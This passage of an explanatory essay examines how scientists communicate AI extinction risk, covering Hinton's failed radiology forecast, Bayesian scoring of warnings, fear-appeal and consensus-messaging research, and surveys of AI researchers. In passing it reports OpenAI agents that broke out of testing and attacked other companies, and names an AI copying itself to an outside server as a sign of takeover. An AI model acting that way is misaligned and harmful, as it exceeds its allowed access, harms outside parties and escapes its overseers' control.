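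Hinton accepts much of the criticism. He told The New York Times in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he calls it "a bad prediction" and says he hadn't foreseen that cheaper readings would lead doctors to order more scans. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who disliked people and did nothing but read scans. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports his admission that he underestimated the time needed by a factor of about three, which would move his five-year forecast to about 2031.

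Critics have used Hinton's forecast about radiologists against his warnings about AI in general. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), published on the conservative site Townhall, brings up the forecast, and its web address refers to what "AI doomerism" gets wrong. A young physician writing in The New Republic in 2024 mentioned the forecast alongside Hinton's reputation as an alarmist. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) overstates the case by citing a shortage of 600 imaging technologists around San Francisco, because technologists take the scans and Hinton's forecast was about the doctors who read them. The article's conclusion is milder, that the episode should make people humble about predicting which jobs AI will erase.

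Gans makes the most useful criticism by separating Hinton's prediction from his recommendation. Hinton had the expertise to predict how well AI would read medical images, but whether hospitals should stop training radiologists also depended on insurance, regulation and radiologists' daily work.

Hinton's radiology forecast is a good reason to doubt his dates, and a better reason to doubt him whenever he calls something obvious. By his own account, he has also made the opposite mistake and expected superintelligence too late. An error in timing can therefore leave people with either more or less time to prepare than they expected.

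### How much a quiet period should count

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much confidence in a forecaster should change when the date passes without a disaster. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a disaster within ten years at 10%, a rival puts it at 1%, and a listener thinks each is equally likely to be right. The chance of ten years without a disaster is 90% if the first forecaster is right and 99% if the rival is. If no disaster occurs, the listener's confidence in the first forecaster should therefore fall from 50% to 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%.

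Suppose the first forecaster had said 60% within three years, against the rival's 1% for the same period. Three quiet years were only 40% likely on that view, so the listener's confidence in the first forecaster should fall to 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.99), or about 29%. Confidence should also fall before the deadline. If the danger is constant over the three years, confidence should be down to about 42% after the first quiet year.

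Quiet periods thus count heavily against bold forecasts with near dates and hardly at all against cautious ones. If the first forecaster repeated the 10% figure every decade, it would take about 23 quiet decades for the listener's confidence to fall from 50% to 10%. This is fair to the forecaster but frustrating for everyone else, because a claim that can survive two centuries of contrary experience is close to untestable. A single disaster would raise the same listener's confidence from 50% to 91%, but if the forecast were of extinction, no one would survive to revise their view.

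The calculation also treats the disaster as the only evidence, although people can learn from lesser events. If AI agents break out of a test and attack other companies, that is evidence of danger even if nobody dies.

### Why a small chance can justify a warning

If a forecaster who warns of a 10% chance will usually look wrong, listeners need some other reason to take the warning seriously. The philosopher Huw Price (2024) offers one in *Big bang, low bar*, arguing that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was answering a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called talk of existential risk from AI "fearmongering" and a distraction from present harms.

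Price starts by comparing the harm from dismissing a real danger with the harm from acting on a false alarm. An emergency room treats many people with chest pain who turn out to be well, because missing a heart attack is so much worse. A criminal court requires strong proof before convicting, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. With AI, wrongly dismissing the danger could kill everyone. Price concludes that people who dismiss the concern must meet a far higher standard of proof than people who raise it, especially when leading researchers are among those raising it.

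His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before the launch, engineers argued for hours that cold would make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for a catastrophe risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers estimated about 1 in 100. If the engineers' estimate was correct, anyone who objected to every launch would have looked wrong about 99 times for each time they were right.

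Price answers two objections. The first is that nobody has objective probabilities for AI. He replies that the shuttle engineers had no large trials to go on either, and that decisions about risk often rest on experts' rough judgements. The second, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can block anything by describing a big enough catastrophe. He agrees, but says this doesn't apply to AI because researchers' estimates are far from tiny.

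That second reply is weaker than it looks, since the estimates come from the people whose judgement is in dispute. Still, a sceptic would have to be very sure those people are wrong to treat the risk as negligible. Price's argument establishes that the danger deserves attention and study, but not that a particular remedy is worth adopting, because the remedy might not work.

### What repeated alarms cost

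An invented example combines the false-alarm effect with Price's argument. In it, a disaster that would cause a loss of 1,000 has a 2% chance of happening. A warning leads people to take precautions, which avert a tenth of the loss, or 100, if the disaster comes and waste 1 if it doesn't. The expected benefit is 2% of 100, or 2, and the expected waste is 98% of 1, or 0.98. The warning is worth giving, with an expected net gain of 1.02, although it will prove false 49 times out of 50.

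Suppose each false alarm then halves the share of the loss that the next warning averts, because fewer people respond.

| Earlier false alarms | Share averted | Expected benefit | Expected waste | Net gain | Lowest probability that justifies a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2.00 | 0.98 | +1.02 | 1.0% |
| One | 5% | 1.00 | 0.98 | +0.02 | 2.0% |
| Two | 2.5% | 0.50 | 0.98 | −0.48 | 3.8% |

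The second warning's benefits barely match its harms, and the third does more harm than good. Price's low bar rises with each false alarm. The first warning also has a larger downside than it seems to, because if it proves false, it reduces the value of the next one by 1.00. A scientist who expects to have better evidence in a year may do well to wait, provided that the danger will not arrive before then.

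*How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more tolerant of false alarms. It argues that up to 99 are worth it to avert a disaster a hundred times worse than a false alarm. This holds only if people still respond to the hundredth alarm.

Halving is a harsh assumption given the tornado studies. If each false alarm reduced the share by a fifth instead, the first four warnings would be worth giving. The example also assumes the waste stays fixed, although people who ignore a warning spend nothing on precautions. If waste halved along with the benefit, each warning would be worth less than the one before, but none would do net harm.

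Precautions can be expensive. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion. For AI, the loss depends on what scientists ask for. An unnecessary safety test wastes some money and a few weeks, while an unnecessary halt could delay medicines for years. The same probability of harm can therefore justify asking for tests but not for a halt.

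### When the warning works

A warning can also look false because people acted on it. If NASA had postponed the *Challenger* launch to a warmer day, the shuttle would probably have flown safely, and the engineers who advised waiting might have been remembered for delaying a mission unnecessarily.

In such cases a quiet period is weak evidence about who was right. Suppose again that a forecaster says 60% within three years, but that the forecaster was assuming no precautions and the precautions people took cut the risk to 5%. Three quiet years are then 95% likely if the forecaster is right, so the listener's confidence in the forecaster should fall only from 50% to 49%.

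Any forecaster whose prediction fails can claim that the warning prevented the disaster, so that claim needs its own evidence. The precautions must have come before the danger passed and been strong enough to matter. The claim is stronger if the harm occurred somewhere that took no precautions, or if inspectors later found the fault that the warning described. If companies slow down and no swarm seizes the internet by September 2027, Amodei's supporters will credit the slowdown and his critics will say there was never any danger. Records of what the companies changed, and how their models behaved in tests before and after, would help settle the argument.

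Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. A Texas radiologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that talk of replacement might put medical students off the specialty. If enough of them had listened to Hinton, the number of radiologists would have fallen, and his forecast would have looked better for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Wording a forecast so that people can score it

Hinton's 2016 remark combined a claim about technology, an implied claim about jobs and advice, which is why people still argue about how wrong he was. He could have said that one AI system would read abdominal scans more accurately than the typical radiologist, with a 60% chance by 2021 and 90% by 2026. He could then have forecast the number of radiologists separately. The accuracy forecast would have missed its 2021 date but met its 2026 one, and the jobs forecast would have been wrong if he had predicted a decline.

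A forecaster can score a dated forecast by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The result is called the Brier score, and lower is better. If the date passes and the event hasn't happened, a forecast of 60% scores 0.36, one of 10% scores 0.01 and one of 1% scores 0.0001. One score can't show whether a forecaster was skilled or lucky, so the forecaster needs many forecasts with different dates. A researcher who fears an AI takeover could also name signs that should appear first, such as an AI model copying itself to an outside server without help, and give the odds of each appearing within a year. If none appeared, the researcher would have reason to revise the larger forecast well before its deadline.

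Forecasters need to take the same care with conditions. Christiano's 50-50 forecast assumed that companies would develop AI as fast as they can, so it shouldn't count as a miss if they slow down. But he would need to say in advance what counts as slowing down, or he could excuse any result. When a forecast gives a range of dates, people tend to remember the earliest, as they did with Hinton's "five years", so a forecaster who means ten years should probably say ten first.

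Giving odds may protect a speaker against the false-alarm effect. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports an experiment in which players decided whether to pay for protection. They took the advised action more often when given probabilities than when given flat recommendations. Flat recommendations sounded more certain than they were, so they suffered more when they proved wrong. Combining the two kept most of the advantages of both. In experiments reported in *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses*, people also understood warnings better and trusted them more when the warnings gave the chance of a tornado. Weather forecasters can check their percentages against thousands of past storms, but AI researchers have no such record to show sceptics.

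## Does an alarming message work better than a measured one?

A warning that states odds is easier to check, but campaigners who want the public to act often prefer alarm framing, wording that stresses catastrophe, fear or urgency. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both work on AI safety, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Others who share their worry think such language makes the public avoid the subject. Psychologists have tested both views since the 1950s, mostly with messages about health.

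### Fear and a workable response

*The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of interactive stories against heavy drinking, describes the extended parallel process model, one of the most widely used theories of frightening messages. According to the model, someone who learns of a threat feels afraid and wants the fear to stop. If they see a response that would work and that they can manage, they adopt it, which reduces the danger. Otherwise, they reduce only the fear, by avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker is exaggerating.

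The theory suggests that alarming warnings about AI may work poorly. A smoker who fears cancer can stop smoking, but someone who fears an AI takeover can do very little alone. They can sign a petition or write to a legislator, but the danger shrinks only if many others do the same and the resulting law works. The 2023 extinction statement proposed no particular measure, so by this theory, readers it frightened would tend to avoid thinking about the danger.

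*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) tested the theory in a meta-analysis that pooled 248 samples with a total of 27,372 people. On average, frightening messages moved people towards the recommended attitude or action by 0.29 standard deviations more than milder messages or none. The effect was 0.43 when the message also assured people that the action worked or that they could carry it out, and 0.21 when it did not.

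A frightening message without a solution was therefore less effective than one with a solution, but it still did some good. The team found no type of message or audience for which fear backfired on average, although it did in some individual experiments. In one of the larger experiments, by Wong and Cappella, a frightening message had almost no effect on people's intentions when it offered little reassurance (−0.01) and a large effect when it offered more (0.81).

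Only 21 of the samples allowed a comparison between very frightening messages and moderately frightening ones. The very frightening messages did no better (a difference of −0.05), but the plausible range runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so there could still be a worthwhile difference in either direction.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined the two kinds of reassurance separately, using 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Frightening messages were more effective when they told people that the recommended action works, but telling people that they were capable of taking it had no detectable effect. If the same holds for AI, a scientist needs to explain why a proposed law would help, but doesn't have to convince listeners that they can personally prevent a takeover.

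Four-fifths of those messages were about health. Fear seems to work less well on environmental topics, which are the most like AI and where one person's effort also achieves little. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of only 0.06 in 11 comparisons on environmental topics. Tannenbaum's team, who counted attitudes as well as intentions and behaviour, had found 0.24 for environmental and social topics.

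Researchers have much less evidence on what people do than on what they say. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 papers, only one of which recorded whether people got vaccinated. In that study, adding fear to the message made no difference. Experts still disagree about how to interpret the evidence. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours frightening messages, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, which campaigns against drug use, considers them ineffective.

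### A gloomy message in 63 countries

Climate change is a closer comparison, because people can reduce the danger only by acting together. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues tested eleven ways of encouraging action on 59,440 people in 63 countries between July 2022 and July 2023. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. A control group read a literary passage.

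Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes. They also said whether they would share a fact about meat, dairy and emissions on social media. Finally, they could complete up to eight pages of a tedious number-searching task, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed.

The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any of the other ten approaches. The fear it raised seems to have helped most with sharing, which took a single click. People who had read the message completed fewer pages of the tree task than the control group, and it reduced support for climate policy among people who had doubted or been unsure about climate change.

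The tree result is hard to interpret. The approaches that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so participants may have run out of patience. One of them, writing a letter for a child to read in the future, was not gloomy and increased policy support more than any other approach. Some of the negative effects remained after Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time. The researchers suggest that people who have just read about an enormous problem may see planting a tree as futile, much as the theory of fear would predict.

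If warnings about AI work the same way, alarming ones will spread further, and polls and news coverage will make them look successful. But they could still have a negative effect on people who doubt the danger, and passing a law usually requires some of those people's votes.

### Tests of AI warnings

Warnings about AI raise people's estimates of the danger, at least in the short term. Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* reports tests on 500 Americans and Dutch people, who each saw one news article or video, such as a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's fears. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised estimates by about five percentage points more than articles.

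A live audience's views shifted by almost the same amount. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to Harvard University to hear Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that advanced AI could kill everyone. He spoke for 13 minutes, then answered objections from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at the university, and questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 attendees gave before and after the event.

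The attendees chose a range for the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, which overstates the change, since the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9% and 54 of the 89 attendees did not change their answer. Newcomers moved most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered it.

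These people were far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so the event is weak evidence of whether he can persuade sceptics. The comparison also leaves out half of the people in the room, and those who stayed to answer twice may have liked the talk more than those who did not.

Neither study had a control group. When researchers ask for a probability, show people a warning and then ask again, many participants will guess which way their answer is supposed to move. Both teams also had an interest in the outcome, because the Existential Risk Observatory campaigns to raise awareness of such dangers and Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk.

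Johanna Roniger ran a better-designed test for her University of Oxford master's dissertation, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by getting out of control. One focused only on the dangers, another highlighted promising work on reducing them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

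The frightening article raised perceived risk most. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers rated the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% of people who had read nothing. But readers also found it less credible, which limited its effect.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, similar to the one that approves medicines. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, which is the result people usually quote, but the differences between the three articles were small enough to be due to chance. The hopeful article's readers were more inclined to think that regulation would work, which fits Bigsby and Albarracín's finding. However, people who felt more fear were more likely to support regulation, and feeling hopeful did not explain people's support.

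The frightening article won the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development, while feelings of hope were associated with less support. Readers who have just learned that capable people are working on the problem may see less need for a pause. In *Wages of Fear*, a defence of fear in climate campaigns, McQueen (2018) argues that appeals to hope have dangers their supporters haven't faced, and a weaker sense of urgency may be one of them.

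Roniger warns that she tested too many things without firm predictions. She also used only one article for each tone, so the articles may have differed in ways other than tone, such as how well she wrote them. Her results suggest that a scientist who wants people to take the danger seriously can use an alarming tone, but one who wants a regulator should use more of the message to explain how it would help. That advice may apply especially to messages for Republicans, who according to Roniger saw more risk from AI than other participants but supported regulation less.

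### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The *Nature* editorial that Price answered was titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". AI systems already reproduce social biases in decisions about people, and people use them to make fake pornography and spread false information. Critics say that speculation about extinction distracts from these harms, and that this suits technology companies.

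Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans but including 1,500 Britons. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the prose would be similar across groups.

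The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was 0.31 points. Relative to the scale's length, that is about half the increase on the five-point scale, and it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

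If the critics are right, the same headlines should have reduced concern about present harms. The table shows how people's ratings of those harms differed from the control group's.

| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

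After the correction, only the increase of 0.18 is statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, the only result that supports the critics, narrowly misses significance. It did not recur in the third experiment, whose published statistics imply that any true fall in perceived impact was probably smaller than 0.2 points. A simple average of the two experiments gives a fall of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi's title therefore slightly overstates the evidence, but their results make a large distraction effect on the public look unlikely.

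Reading five headlines is a weak substitute for three years of news, because it takes only a minute or two and no famous scientist is speaking. Participants had also probably heard the main warnings already, which would leave less for the headlines to change. But the study could also overstate the effect, since few people ever see five alarming headlines about AI in a row.

The experiments also don't test whether warnings distract institutions, which is the kind of distraction critics have most reason to fear. A survey respondent can give every risk the highest rating, but legislatures have limited days for hearings, foundations have fixed budgets, and newspapers have limited front-page space. A committee that spends its spring on superintelligence may put off a bill on biased hiring software, even though its voters care about both. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have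 to track committee agendas, grants and news coverage before and after a prominent warning.

Hoes and Gilardi found that people thought AI much more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. This reassures anyone who fears that talk of extinction has crowded out other concerns about AI. Some campaigners also see it as a reason to talk about something other than extinction.

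### Extinction or everyday harms

The Seismic Foundation wants to mobilise the public on AI. Its paper *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) accepts that AI could cause human extinction but advises campaigners to start with jobs, relationships and mental health. It gives three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. They also pay little attention to dangers they can't connect with their own lives.

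To support this, they point out that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the warnings of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" rose sharply only in August 2025, when the press was reporting suicides linked to chatbots. In their June 2025 survey of five countries, 60% of people were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. But they also put concern about losing control of AI at around 60%, so a lower level of worry doesn't explain why extinction is a weak message.

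They then asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. The team wrote three messages on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last.

The results give less support for leading with mental health. That theme also did poorly, mainly because of one message in which an AI therapist made someone doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme was average. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, although they too describe a catastrophe. Being unable to picture a disaster may put people off more than its scale does.

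Forced-choice questions show only which messages people prefer. One of the six themes has to come last even if all of them would move people to act, and people may be poor judges of which ones would. In focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely thought of politics as the answer, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. A message can therefore be compelling without creating demand for a law.

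The claim about death also looks doubtful. In Tannenbaum's meta-analysis, frightening messages that mentioned death still worked, with an effect of 0.16 standard deviations on the same day and 0.35 after more than two weeks. Roniger's frightening article about catastrophe increased support for both regulation and a pause. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge they have no direct experimental evidence that these psychological barriers apply to AI.

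Everyday harms may also have the advantage of making people angry. In two online experiments with Americans, the economist Stantcheva and her co-authors used videos to induce emotions and found that anger changed views on policy much more than fear did. A parent whose child was harmed through a chatbot has a company to blame, while an AI takeover hasn't happened yet, so there is less to be angry about.

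Warnings about everyday harms may win more support, but their effect also depends on which policies people end up supporting. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over chatbots and children will lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could also reduce catastrophic risks. They compare this to how worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single environmental agenda. But they admit that such a campaign could stop at age limits or parental controls, which might satisfy the public without giving regulators new power to control dangerous systems.

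That could easily happen, because a law about consumer products takes effect when a company sells something. OpenAI was still testing its agents when they attacked other firms, so neither an age limit on chatbots nor an audit that began only at release would have made a difference. A campaign that starts with children would have to persuade its supporters to also back rules on what companies do in their own laboratories, and many of them might think the problem was already solved.

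Leading with everyday harms is also harder for scientists than for campaign groups, which can choose the subject that works best. An AI researcher has no special knowledge of teenage mental health or the labour market, and a scientist whom the public trusts for honesty has to say what worries them most. If Hinton talked mainly about jobs while privately fearing extinction, people who found out would have reason to wonder what else he was holding back.

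Scientists who warn about loss of control can still choose how to describe it. Trippenbach's team tested its messages in October 2025, nine months before OpenAI's disclosure. Scientists can now describe what the agents in that disclosure did, then say which test or limit might have stopped them. This would make the danger easier to picture and offer a response, but the 2025 results can't show whether it would work better than messages about jobs.

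## What happens when experts disagree, and do formal assessments help?

Other scientists may contradict even a carefully worded warning about AI. Hinton and Bengio shared their Turing Award with Yann LeCun, who told The Wall Street Journal in October 2024 that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." Listeners who can't judge the technical arguments may reasonably ask what most AI researchers think.

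### How divided AI researchers are

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. Its most often quoted result is the researchers' estimate of how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Kestin and Soares report that the 1,321 people who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

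The median and mean differ because some respondents gave much higher estimates than the rest. At least half said 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27% to bring the mean up to 16.2%. A journalist could honestly report either that the typical AI researcher sees a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe or that researchers on average see a one-in-six chance.

Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Grace and colleagues found that respondents disagreed on whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority.

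At least one participant, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, regretted taking part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Grace replies that it is important to know whether most researchers consider the danger real. A survey can show that many researchers are worried, but if they are imagining different AI systems and different dates, the median of their answers isn't an estimate of any one event.

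O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, describe a larger survey of more than 4,000 researchers. According to Tech Brew (2025), they ran it in the summer of 2024, before companies released models that reason at length before answering. 54% of researchers said AI had more benefits than risks, 33% said the two were roughly equal and 9% said the risks were greater. The survey also included an open-ended question about what worried them most. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes from the replies that researchers are mostly not concerned about that threat.

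That conclusion goes too far, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still expect AI to do more good than harm, and may worry more about false information, which is already spreading. People also tend to answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first, whereas those asked for a probability will give a number even if they have hardly thought about the subject.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, early November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most capable models. Opinion may well have shifted since 2023, given the events of the summer. But the new survey used a different question and a different sample, so it can't establish a trend, and researchers can favour a slowdown for reasons other than the risk of extinction.

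The 2023 survey remains the usual benchmark for the probability of extinction. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace ran the survey again in 2024 and the results are due soon. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (16 November 2026) still compares its results with the 2023 answers. Its researchers asked 241 AI language models the same question, and almost all named loss of control as the most likely cause. Language models learn from what people have written, so their answers can't be counted as 241 additional expert opinions.

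Individual researchers have given much higher figures. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Averaging these figures with each other or with the survey's would not be meaningful, because they are answers to different questions.

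Experts can also divide into camps with few people in between. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, asked 350 experts who would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035. Of these, 46% expected only a few countries and companies, while 54% expected dozens. CFR attributes the split to disagreement over whether progress will continue to require ever more computing power. Averaging the two views would produce a forecast that hardly any of the experts shared.

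### What the sceptics argue

LeCun argues that language models, the basis of today's leading AI systems, don't understand the physical world and can't plan well, so making them larger won't produce human-level intelligence. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to build a different kind of AI that learns how the world works. He also argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will build limits into AI and make it safe as they did jet engines, by improving the design over many years.

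The first argument has become harder to defend as language models have improved. Klainerman discusses a large collection of AI-produced mathematical results that OpenAI published in October 2026. Success in mathematics doesn't show that a model understands the physical world, but a model can attack companies over the internet without that understanding. The second argument depends on having time to learn from failures. Jet engines allowed this because they failed one at a time and couldn't deceive their testers, but AI models may differ in both respects.

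By contrast, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve quickly. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to affect the world, and think people can limit that power without first solving the alignment problem. They prefer measures that help society withstand accidents and attacks, and warn that restricting AI to a few trusted companies would concentrate power.

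In 2024, they also argued that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can base a probability on how often similar events have happened, as insurers do for car crashes; on a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids; or on personal judgement. Human extinction caused by AI has no precedent and no accepted theory, so forecasters can rely only on judgement, and stating a judgement as a number makes it look more precise than it is.

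Price would point to the *Challenger* engineers, who also had little more than their judgement to go on, but they asked NASA only to delay the launch until a warmer day. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against drastic measures, such as a long halt, that are worthwhile only if the risk is high. It is weak against better security or testing, which would be useful even if the risk of extinction were tiny.

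The two sides therefore disagree mainly about speed. If AI can rapidly improve itself and act widely before people adopt it, society may not have decades to adapt. The July 2026 breach is some evidence for the alarmed side, because OpenAI's agents affected other companies before anyone had deployed them. A defender of Narayanan's view could reply that the breach was a security failure that ordinary security measures would have contained.

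### What happens when people learn that experts agree

Climate change campaigners can use a simpler message. A consensus message states how many experts agree on a claim, most famously that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. According to what psychologists call the gateway belief model, people who learn this raise their estimate of the agreement, then become more convinced and more worried themselves, and finally become more likely to support action.

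*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* tested two such messages on 10,527 people. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. A second group also read that 88% agree it is a crisis, and a control group read neither message. Beforehand, 72% of participants underestimated the agreement on human causes, and the average guess was 12 percentage points too low.

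The first message corrected much of that error, with an effect of 0.47 standard deviations. Its effects on people's own beliefs and worry were much smaller. Belief in climate change and its human causes rose by 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations. Worry rose by 0.05, an increase that could be due to chance. The message did not directly increase support for public action.

Adding that scientists call climate change a crisis made no further difference. Participants had underestimated agreement on that point by only four percentage points on average, so they had little to correct. Both messages changed perceptions most among people who had most underestimated the consensus, including people on the right and those with less trust in climate scientists. However, the study used a convenience sample, and 68% of participants had a university degree.

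AI researchers couldn't simply copy the method, since they have no 97% figure on extinction. An accurate summary of their views might even reduce concern, because someone who assumes from the news that most AI researchers expect a catastrophe would be reassured to learn that the median estimate in 2023 was 5%. An honest message could instead report that most researchers agreed on the need for more research into reducing AI's risks, though few people would find that alarming.

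People also judge experts by how much they agree with each other. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, surveyed 2,545 Americans and asked them to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans cause climate change. At each level, participants rated their own belief on a 100-point scale, along with how skilled and biased they thought the scientists were.

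Among the 847 people who had read nothing else about the scientists, each extra percentage point of agreement raised belief by 0.24 points. At that rate, going from an evenly divided field to 97% agreement would raise belief by about 11 points. Each point of agreement also raised the perceived skill of the scientists in the majority by 0.15 points and their perceived bias by 0.11. Both increases make sense, because a field may agree when its members are good at finding the truth or when they share a prejudice.

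Near-unanimity made some people suspicious. When the imagined agreement rose from 97% to 99%, 54% of participants lowered their belief. Many of these changes were probably careless or random, since 42% also lowered their belief when agreement rose from 50% to 75%. In a separate part of the study, participants who read a paragraph on the long history of climate science rated the majority's skill about 2 points higher and were about 2 points more convinced.

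If the same holds for AI, people who learn that AI researchers are divided may conclude that the danger is doubtful and that the researchers lack the skill to judge it. They would also have less reason to suspect a conspiracy. The paragraph on history raised perceived skill, so a scientist who explains why colleagues disagree about AI might limit the damage, but Orchinik and colleagues didn't test such an explanation.

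Messages about scientific consensus can promote AI as well as warn about it. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) describes two experiments with messages about scientists' agreement on socially beneficial AI. The messages made people think that more scientists agreed. This perception was linked to more favourable beliefs and more hope, which were in turn linked to greater support for AI research. Hope mattered more among people who thought scientists work well together, while beliefs mattered more among people who doubted it. These indirect effects depend on the researchers having put the steps in the right order.

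### Why signatures don't measure agreement

Without a figure like 97%, campaigners often use signatures instead. On 18 November 2026, the Future of Life Institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a statement whose summary begins "Experts agree". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) claims a broad consensus that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. It cites the 2023 extinction statement and a survey in which 38% of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, while the other 62% put it lower.

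Signatories select themselves. An organiser invites people who seem likely to agree, and those who do may sign, while everyone else does nothing. The resulting count doesn't include how many people could have signed, so readers can't work out what share did. For example, the site of *Pacing the Frontier* doesn't show how many employees read the statement and declined.

Suppose a fifth of the people who agree with a statement sign it. A thousand signatures would then mean that 5,000 people agree, which is half of a field of 10,000 but only 5% of a field of 100,000. The number of signatures alone therefore doesn't show what share of the field agrees.

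Opponents of climate policy took advantage of this. Their Global Warming Petition Project collected more than 31,000 signatures from Americans with science degrees who rejected the case for human-caused warming, almost as many as the pause letter collected. Millions of Americans have science degrees, and few of the signatories did climate research.

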